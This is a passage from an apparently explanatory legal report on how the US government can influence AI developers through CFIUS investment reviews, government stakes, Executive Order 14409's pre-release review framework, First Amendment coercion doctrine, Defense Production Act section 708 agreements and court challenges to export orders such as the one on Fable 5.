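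In 2018 Congress extended the reviews to some smaller stakes, and Treasury published the detailed rules in the Federal Register in January 2020. The business must make critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data on US citizens. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the deal must also give the investor at least one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
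- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to send an observer to board meetings;
- a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rule on smaller stakes, though CFIUS can still review a deal that gives them control.

A developer with a popular chatbot very probably qualifies because of the data it holds. For example, the rules cover a business that has identifiable health information on more than a million people, and many users ask chatbots about their illnesses.

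The critical technology test is harder for a developer to assess, because the definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* depends on the export-control lists. BIS has deleted the entry for unpublished model weights, so they no longer count through that entry. A developer might still qualify by designing its own chips or writing encryption software. For older investments, what matters is whether the technology was on a list when the parties made the deal, usually when they signed a binding agreement. Because BIS did not enforce the entry for weights, lawyers could argue either way about investments made while that entry was on the list.

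Most filings are voluntary. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires one in two situations:

- An investor acquires a substantial interest in a business of one of the three kinds, and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. The rules set these levels at 25% of the votes in the business and 49% of the votes in the investor.
- The business makes a critical technology that would need an export licence to go to the investor. Most licence exceptions do not remove the duty to file.

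The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. If they don't, they risk a penalty of $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### A 4% stake, with and without a board observer

Suppose a private foreign fund agrees in January 2027 to buy 4% of a developer in Austin for $800 million, and plans to complete the purchase on March 31. The developer designs its own chips, and sending the designs to the fund's home country would require an export licence.

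If the fund receives only shares, with the usual dividends and votes, CFIUS cannot review the purchase. The fund may see financial reports, because these do not count as technical information. The fund files nothing and completes the deal on March 31.

Now suppose the fund may also send a non-voting observer to the developer's board meetings. The price and percentage are the same, but CFIUS can now review the investment. The parties also have to file because of the chip designs.

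| Stage | Time limit | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The parties file a declaration, a short form of about five pages | 30 days before completion | March 1 |
| CFIUS responds | 30 days | March 31 |
| CFIUS accepts a full notice, if it has asked for one | None | April 13 |
| Review | 45 days | May 28 |
| Investigation, if CFIUS needs one | 45 days | July 12 |
| The president decides, if CFIUS refers the deal | 15 days | July 27 |

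In extraordinary circumstances CFIUS can extend the investigation by 15 days, which would move the president's deadline to August 11. The filing rule alone does not stop the fund from completing the purchase on March 31 while CFIUS is still considering it. But CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during a review, and if the fund has already bought the shares, it may have to sell them.

Reviews can take longer than the time limits suggest. The limits stop running during government shutdowns, which added more than 120 days in total in 2025, according to CFIUS's annual report. Parties that need longer to negotiate can also withdraw their notice and refile it. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51. Still, CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting the shutdowns.

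The first example in the filing rule can mislead because it applies an industry test that Treasury dropped in 2020. In the example, an investor takes a 4% stake with a board observer, and the parties need not file. The current test is whether the technology would need an export licence.

A fund that starts as a passive investor cannot avoid review by adding the observer later, because CFIUS can also review a change in an investor's rights. The fund could instead invest through an American-managed fund. In an example in the eCFR, CFIUS cannot review a foreign investor's indirect stake when the investor sits on such a fund's advisory board but has no control over the fund and no access to the American company's technology or board.

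### What CFIUS can demand

CFIUS can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions meant to reduce the risk from a deal. Its 2025 agreements included these conditions, among others:

- limits on sharing technical information with the investor;
- separate computer networks, or facilities located only in the United States;
- a security officer, director or board observer whom the government approves;
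- advance approval of visits by foreign nationals;
- government approval before the investor increases its stake;
- guaranteed supply to the government for a fixed period.

Officials can enforce these terms through inspections, outside audits and penalties. In the Austin example, CFIUS might let the observer attend most board meetings but make them leave when directors discuss chip designs or the protection of model weights. A government-approved security officer could then check that the developer had not shared the same material by email.

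CFIUS may only address a risk that arises from the transaction, which limits its use in regulating AI safety. It could restrict what the foreign fund learns about a model that can help design biological weapons. It could not easily require the developer to test that model before release, because the danger to the public would be the same if every shareholder were American. A supply guarantee also needs a link to the investor, such as evidence that the fund might persuade the developer to stop serving the armed forces.

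CFIUS used mitigation measures or conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, or about 12%. Some of these were temporary, or protected the government while the parties abandoned a deal. CFIUS cleared only 15 notices with a mitigation agreement, about 7%, down from about 15% in 2023, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). The Trump administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from hostile countries, but Dechert notes that the decline began before the administration took office.

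Companies can refuse the terms if they are willing to give up the deal. In seven cases from 2025, the parties abandoned a transaction because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or because the parties did not want the terms it offered.

### What only the president can do

CFIUS can suspend a deal during a review, but only the president can prohibit it or, if it has already closed, order the investor to divest (sell its stake). Under section 4565, the president must first find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security. The president must also judge that other laws, apart from IEEPA, do not give adequate authority to deal with the threat. The attorney general can then ask a federal district court to enforce the order.

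Presidents seldom use this power, partly because companies tend to withdraw when they expect to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* counted only five investments that presidents had blocked up to then. Two of the notices filed in 2025 ended in a presidential order to divest.

The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision or findings, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that courts can still review the procedure. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012, near Navy training airspace. It notified CFIUS only after completing the purchase. That September, President Obama ordered it to sell the projects and remove what it had built.

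Ralls argued that the government had taken its property without due process, because officials never told it what evidence they had. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case, agreed. She found no clear sign that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims about procedure. Before the president prohibits a deal, the government has to tell the parties about the planned action, show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by not filing before the purchase.

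The ruling required a fairer process, but Ralls still sold the wind farms under a settlement in 2015. Under the ruling, officials cannot withhold all their evidence simply by citing national security. Henderson's reasoning would probably also let a developer sue if it could show that the president ordered a divestment to punish its speech.

### No foreign investor, no review

If a pension fund in Sacramento bought the same 4% of the Austin developer with the same board observer, CFIUS would have no jurisdiction, even if the developer's models were dangerous or its executives had refused to work with the Pentagon. CFIUS also cannot review a merger between two American-owned developers. Antitrust officials can, but only for its effect on competition.

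Foreign investors cannot avoid review just by buying through an American company, as Ralls shows, because review depends on who controls the buyer. But CFIUS can only review deals that involve a foreign buyer, so it cannot review a developer's fundraising if all the money comes from Americans.

### How much leverage past investments give

The leading developers have taken foreign money. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, describes Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic. Anthropic named Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's GIC among the main investors in the $30 billion funding round it announced in February 2026. The round valued the company at $380 billion, so the round's investors together bought about 8% of it. Japan's SoftBank said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11% of OpenAI.

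CFIUS can review such investments years later if the parties never filed, because its power to call in a transaction never expires (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). Once CFIUS has cleared an investment, it and the president can reopen it only if the parties gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has cleared a particular stake.

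Whether CFIUS can review a foreign investment in a developer depends more on the investor's rights than on the size of its stake. CFIUS cannot review an 8% stake if it is passive, but it might be able to review a 1% stake that comes with a board observer. Developers rarely publish these terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their foreign investors CFIUS could review.

Even a successful review would mainly hurt the investor. If the president made the fund in the Austin example sell its shares, another buyer would pay the fund for them, and the developer would keep the original $800 million. Officials could threaten the developer itself only by making its next funding round slower or more expensive. Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, applied for a stock market listing in September 2024, but a CFIUS review of an investment by Abu Dhabi's G42 delayed its plans. The two companies changed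 the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

A six-month delay could seriously damage a developer that needs billions of dollars for chips. But the developer can reduce that risk by giving foreign investors no special rights or by finding American investors instead. The president could also block a foreign shareholder's interests under IEEPA. Neither power gives officials much leverage over a developer with plenty of willing American investors.

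### The US Steel veto

CFIUS gives the government far more leverage when a foreign company wants to buy the whole business. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.1 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase on June 13, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. CFIUS's annual report describes a transaction with the same history but doesn't name the companies.

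Under the agreement, US Steel gave the government a "golden share". The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the president appoint a director and veto decisions including moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs or production abroad, and cutting promised investment. Nippon Steel also promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. In September 2025, US Steel told workers that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use its veto, according to the Wall Street Journal.

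No statute gives the president a general veto over plant closures. The government obtained a veto over closures at U.S. Steel because Nippon Steel needed its permission to buy the company. Some of the terms seem only loosely connected to the risk of Japanese ownership, though the statute does let officials consider whether domestic industry can meet defense needs. The companies had little reason to challenge terms they had accepted to complete the deal.

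If a foreign company tried to buy an American AI developer, officials could ask for a similar share, with a veto over moving model weights or research teams abroad. A veto over model releases would be harder to connect to the buyer's nationality, but the parties might accept it anyway. The government would need something else to bargain with for developers that are not for sale to a foreign buyer.

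### Government stakes in Intel and, perhaps, OpenAI

The government could bargain with subsidies when it sought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. On August 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump called for its chief executive to resign, Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards that Intel had won but not yet received: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to expand chip manufacturing, and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. The government also gave up its right to reclaim some earlier grants or share in the profits from them.

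Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without selling any. In return, it got more certain payment and fewer conditions. The government got a valuable investment but little control over Intel, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Its golden share in US Steel, by contrast, pays nothing but gives it a veto.

The CHIPS Act authorizes grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not expressly mention buying shares. Commerce's best argument that it may buy them is that the Act also lets it enter into other transactions on terms it considers appropriate. Lawyers can dispute whether that covers a stake in a company, but since Intel agreed to sell shares to the government, it is unclear who would have both a reason and the standing to sue.

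Officials then considered taking stakes in AI developers, an idea that *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on in June 2026. By early July, OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage and that Altman had argued for giving the public a financial stake in the company. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a similar arrangement, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

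The legal basis would depend on how the government got the shares:

- **Buying them.** The government needs money that Congress has provided for a purpose that covers the purchase. CHIPS Act money is for semiconductors. The Pentagon used Title III of the Defense Production Act when it bought $400 million of stock in the rare-earths company MP Materials in July 2025, but the president would normally have to find that private industry could not meet a defense need in time without help. That is hard to say of developers that raise tens of billions of dollars privately.
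- **Accepting them as a gift.** Under 31 U.S.C. 3113, Treasury can accept shares on condition that it sells them and uses the money to reduce the public debt. Treasury and Commerce can also accept property that helps their own work, which is a thin basis for holding a large stake in OpenAI for years.
- **Demanding them in exchange for a licence.** Commerce may not charge a fee for considering an export licence application, under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c). Officials could say that shares are not a fee, but a company that had to hand them over to resume sales would have a good answer.

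To keep the shares and pay the dividends to the public, the government would need a new law, because only Congress can decide how to spend Treasury money. Owning 5% would not let officials delay a model or change its safeguards. They would need special rights like those in the US Steel share, and OpenAI would have to agree to them.

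## Securing cooperation through agreements in place of orders

Officials can influence when a developer releases a model by asking it to wait, even if the government owns no shares in the company. Much of the Trump administration's influence over releases in 2026 came through such requests, and the main document behind them is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2.

### What the order says

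The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and other offices 60 days to carry out two tasks.

The first was to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model meets the threshold and so becomes a covered frontier model. A model that could help make biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

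The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on March 31 and to everyone else on May 15. The government's access would start on March 1 at the earliest. The order does not limit how long only the partners have the model, which in this example is about six weeks.

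Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A White House official later described this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it only prevents section 3 from being read as creating a licensing power. Agencies may still use the powers they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves, and ten days after the signing Commerce used export controls against Fable 5. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) alone to sue an official who demanded approval of a release.

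The order cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority, without naming a particular statute. It hardly needs one, because the president can tell officials to test models and talk to companies. But a developer that declines to take part breaks no law, and the order provides no penalty for refusing.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed voluntarily to give the government's standards agency access to major models for testing before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also notes that the order's framework will have gaps if developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

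### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a model ready before the framework existed. On June 24, Altman told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group because the government had asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

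Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. In a memo quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback.

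Officials were worried about hacking. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and did not want this process to become the long-term default, partly because it kept good tools from people defending networks. Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to teiss.

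Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Altman nonetheless said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026).

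### Customer lists and an unpublished framework

The White House had taken an interest in customer lists before the order. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House objected to the expansion over security and computing capacity.

In July, CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would require developers to get the government's approval before giving any partner early access to a model, as summarized in Quartz (2026). The requirement would affect Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given Mythos to selected cybersecurity partners, and OpenAI's similar Daybreak group. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the White House again said that companies make these decisions themselves. If the report is right, the program goes beyond the order, which describes developers and the government selecting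 partners together and gives neither a veto.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They did not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies that attended a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller developers were unhappy about being left out. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

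People briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" also sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the order. During the government's 30 days, the model must stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

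In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime, though he thought it sensible. He did not name the models or say what legal power, if any, officials had used. Some of the cases may already be known, such as Fable 5. A "rejection" could mean anything from a formal order to advice that a developer chose to follow.

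### When a request is hard to refuse

A developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider what officials could do next, how likely they are to do it, and how much the company would lose. OpenAI waited 13 days between the preview and the public release of GPT-5.6, while the licence requirement on Fable lasted 18 days. If OpenAI had known both figures and cared only about lost days, waiting would have made sense only if it thought the chance of a similar export order was above 13/18, or about 72%. But on June 24 nobody outside the government knew when Fable would return. If OpenAI had expected a 60-day shutdown, a 22% chance would have been enough to justify waiting. An order with no end date can therefore influence other companies even if they think they will probably never receive one.

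The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest argument that these requests amount to licensing. It accepts that no single step created a licence requirement, but argues that the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides in practice when a company may release a model. It also argues that the export order against Anthropic shows other companies what may happen if they resist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different political direction, and adds that nobody, including the officials who give approval, knows how to qualify for it.

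The administration's defenders can reply that companies cooperate because they benefit. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' source, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why that cooperation began. Altman said the executive order "gets the balance right", according to VKTR, and later called the government's technical abilities "impressive" in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A government review can reveal weaknesses the developer missed and reassure customers such as banks. It may also make a sudden restriction less likely, though this is a benefit only because companies fear such restrictions.

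Cooperating may not protect a developer from later restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the company released it on June 9. Commerce restricted it three days later. If this account is right, cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which gives other developers less reason to cooperate even though they now have more to fear. Developers that take part can also expect probing questions from officials about a model's design and training data, according to the Congressional Research Service, which warns that hackers may target the federal systems that hold the answers.

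The critics describe what happened to OpenAI in June more accurately. The company had wanted an open launch, but it changed its plans at the government's request and let officials vet its customers. The critics' case is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the framework reportedly excludes open models and many less advanced ones. The administration could show that companies can refuse by pointing to a developer that declined a review and released its covered model without trouble, but no such case is publicly known.

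An actual licensing system would protect developers better than the order does in some respects. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants published criteria for which models are covered, written reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. Her most useful proposal is that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. The order leaves it unclear what happens after the 30-day period ends.

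### The legal test for coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to criticise a company and try to persuade it, but not to threaten it in order to suppress speech, even if they never issue an order.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that government requests backed by threats can be unconstitutional even when no one is legally required to comply. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and a distributor who ignored the lists broke no law. The Court still found the system unconstitutional, because people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

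In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who had run New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court discussed four factors that lower courts use as guides, none of them decisive: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

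Several people have described the GPT-5.6 request, but their accounts conflict on one important point. Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports secondhand that he warned Altman not to release it without approval.

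| Consideration | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Lutnick's reported warning | The two White House offices "asked", and Altman called the talks collaborative |
| Regulatory power | Lutnick's department had restricted Fable 12 days earlier | The two White House offices cannot block a release |
| How OpenAI took it | Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news", and OpenAI called it the best path to wider release | OpenAI described its participation as voluntary and had already been sharing its plans |
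| Mention of consequences | Lutnick did not need to mention what had just happened to Anthropic | Nobody has reported an explicit threat |

If Lutnick gave the warning, a court could well find that a reasonable company would have understood it as a threat. *Bantam Books* suggests that the polite wording of the White House request would not prevent that finding. If Lutnick only asked about testing, the government would have the stronger case.

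OpenAI would then have to show that officials meant to punish or suppress speech, which would be much harder. The Rhode Island commission objected to what the books said, and Vullo allegedly objected to the NRA's advocacy, but the officials who contacted OpenAI were worried about cyberattacks. Whether a model's output counts as speech is also unsettled. On the facts known so far, OpenAI would probably lose a First Amendment claim even if it could prove that the request was a threat.

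A customer might have a stronger claim, for example if officials struck a newspaper from the list of early users because of its reporting on the president. The newspaper could show that its speech was protected and that officials meant to punish it for that speech. It would also have to prove that the government, not OpenAI, caused its exclusion. Social media users failed to prove that connection in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Written government feedback on each proposed customer would make the connection much easier to prove.

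To keep a request voluntary, an official should put it in writing, give it an end date and say that refusal will have no consequences. Keeping the people who make the request separate from those who could issue an export order also helps. The developer should ask in writing whether the law requires it to comply. The official will then either identify a power that the developer can challenge or confirm that it may refuse.

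### Agreements among competitors under section 708

Executive Order 14409 covers each developer's relationship with the government, but some risks call for an agreement among the developers. For example, three developers might want to delay releasing any model that can find a certain class of software flaw until hospitals have installed the fixes. Each may be unwilling to wait alone because its rivals would take its customers.

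Antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to delay their products, since doing so restricts supply. Informal encouragement from officials is not a reliable defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support gasoline prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

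Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) offers a formal route. Congress exempted it from the Act's expiry date, so it would survive a lapse of Title I. The steps are:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. A delegated official must also consult the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and get the attorney general's approval, before starting talks with companies.
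2. The agency announces each meeting to develop the agreement in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs it, representatives of both antitrust agencies attend, and the agency keeps a full transcript. The public may attend unless the subject is one that the law allows officials to discuss in private, such as classified information.
3. The official responsible for the agreement approves it, certifies in writing that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
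4. The attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publishes that finding in the Federal Register.
5. The agreement lasts up to five years, after which officials must repeat the certification and the finding to renew it. The antitrust agencies monitor it in the meantime, and the attorney general can change or end it.

A company that follows these rules has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims for what it does to develop or carry out the agreement. It must prove that its actions fell within the agreement's scope, and it loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also gives a defense against breach-of-contract claims, but only if the breach resulted predominantly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. This contract defense is narrower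 than the protection section 707 gives a company that obeys a compulsory order.

The Maritime Administration uses section 708 for agreements under which shipping companies make vessels available to the military. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The agency held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. In 2025 the Energy Department began using section 708 to bring nuclear fuel companies together.

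No section 708 agreement covering AI is publicly known, and a secret one could not validly take effect because the attorney general must publish the finding on competition. The unpublished August framework therefore gives developers no defense under section 708. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that share threat information through the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June order. Even if it does, sharing information about a software flaw is different from agreeing to delay a product. Congress also let the 2015 law lapse for several weeks in 2025, so a company would need to check that it is in force before relying on it.

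The three developers in the example could probably satisfy the national defense requirement, since hospitals are critical infrastructure. Time would be a bigger problem, because if they needed as long as the medical suppliers did, the models they wanted to hold back might no longer be the strongest on the market. They could avoid this by negotiating a standing agreement in advance that defines which capability triggers a delay and how long the delay can last. A rival that stayed out of the agreement could still release its model. The attorney general would also have to consider whether the market leaders could use the agreement to keep smaller competitors away from customers.

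The NSA's request to pause cryptography research shows when developers might need section 708. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each pause separately without making an agreement that antitrust law restricts. But a company might reasonably refuse to pause unless its rivals did too, and an approved agreement would give them an antitrust defense for promising each other to pause.

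## Challenging a government order in court

A developer can decline a request, but once officials issue a binding order, the developer has to comply, negotiate or sue. Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). It requires agencies to give the public notice of most new rules and a chance to comment. It also lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's statutory authority, skip required procedures or violate the Constitution. Congress has exempted some of the powers that officials use on AI companies from parts of the APA, which leaves challengers with claims that are harder to win.

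The only known lawsuit against the June 2026 export order on Fable 5 came from a customer. Legion Legaltech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, 11 days after Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. The defendants included Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

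### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The company that receives an order nearly always has it. Customers and suppliers have more to prove, because their injury depends partly on another company's decision.

Legion is an American company, but some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce's order covered those developers directly, so Legion could easily link the government to their loss of access. The order did not cover Legion's American staff, who lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

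Legion would have argued that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a citizenship question on the census. It did so again in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), where fuel producers challenged emissions rules that applied to carmakers. Unlike the social media platforms in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Anthropic had no reason of its own to cut users off, and it restored Fable the day after Commerce lifted the controls. Legion would therefore probably have had standing.

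Some other users who lost access to Fable would have had fewer claims. One was the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Foreign organizations outside the United States generally cannot claim rights under the US Constitution, so the institute would have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority.

### Which court, and by when

The right court depends on the statute behind the order:

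| Power | Does the APA apply? | Where to sue | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I and section 705 | Its rulemaking sections do not, though the Act has its own 30-day comment period, which officials can waive in urgent cases (50 U.S.C. 4559). Its judicial review sections do. | District court | Six years |
| Export controls | Mostly not. Congress excluded both rulemaking and judicial review, with an exception for penalty hearings (50 U.S.C. 4821). | District court, for the claims that remain | Six years in court; 45 days for an internal appeal to the head of BIS |
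| IEEPA | Yes for Treasury and Commerce, no for the president | District court, or the Court of International Trade for tariffs | Six years |
| Secrecy orders | The statute contains no exemption, but courts have hardly tested it | The Patent Office, then the Secretary of Commerce, then probably district court | 60 days to appeal to the Secretary after the office refuses a petition |
| CFIUS | Courts cannot review the president's decision or findings. Constitutional claims about procedure survive. | D.C. Circuit only (50 U.S.C. 4565(e)) | None in the section |
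| Supply-chain exclusion, section 4713 | A separate review law takes its place (41 U.S.C. 1327) | D.C. Circuit only | 60 days from notice |
| Supply-chain exclusion, section 3252 | Yes, unless the Pentagon formally limits disclosure of its reasons | District court | Six years |

28 U.S.C. 2401(a) sets a six-year limit for filing most civil suits against the United States. That long window is of little use to a developer that has lost its main product, because a company that waits months will struggle to convince a judge that it needs urgent help. Congress amends these provisions often enough that a lawyer should check the current text on the day of filing.

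A challenge with a good argument still fails if it is filed in the wrong court. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a suit that importers had filed in a district court, because tariff disputes belong in the Court of International Trade. The Court accepted the same argument in a companion case that other importers had filed in the Court of International Trade.

Plaintiffs also have to choose the right defendants. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so companies usually sue the officials who carry out a presidential order. Anthropic sued many agencies over the president's instruction to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most claims, but entered judgment for agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken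 only interim measures. Anthropic also won under section 558 of the APA, which bars agencies from imposing sanctions that no law authorizes. That section is useful against agencies that follow a presidential instruction without statutory authority of their own.

### When Congress has excluded ordinary review

Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The APA claim would probably have failed before a court reached its merits, because of the exemption for export controls. Legion could not have used the APA to argue that Commerce skipped public comment or gave no reasons.

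Even where the APA is excluded, courts can stop officials who exceed their statutory powers, as they did long before the APA was passed in 1946. Lawyers call this an *ultra vires* claim, Latin for "beyond the powers", and it is much harder to win than an APA claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the agency must have acted entirely beyond its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football and said they rarely succeed.

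The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar test to export controls in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on a trade blacklist over forced labour in Xinjiang, and the company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. The court refused to suspend the listing because the Act did not clearly prohibit it.

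Legion would have had the same difficulty. Commerce has a weak claim that using a model is an export, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law. But Congress's definition of "export" does not specifically bar Commerce from covering remote use. A judge could think Commerce had misread the Act and still rule for the government because the error was not plain enough.

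The clearest prohibition Legion cited was IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. But Commerce had acted under the Export Control Reform Act, and the export rules have no such limit, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Legion would have had a stronger argument under the notice-and-comment requirement in section 4817(a) of title 50. If the government never met that requirement for AI models, Commerce skipped a mandatory step in one of the two provisions it relied on. The government would have answered that the other provision gave it enough authority.

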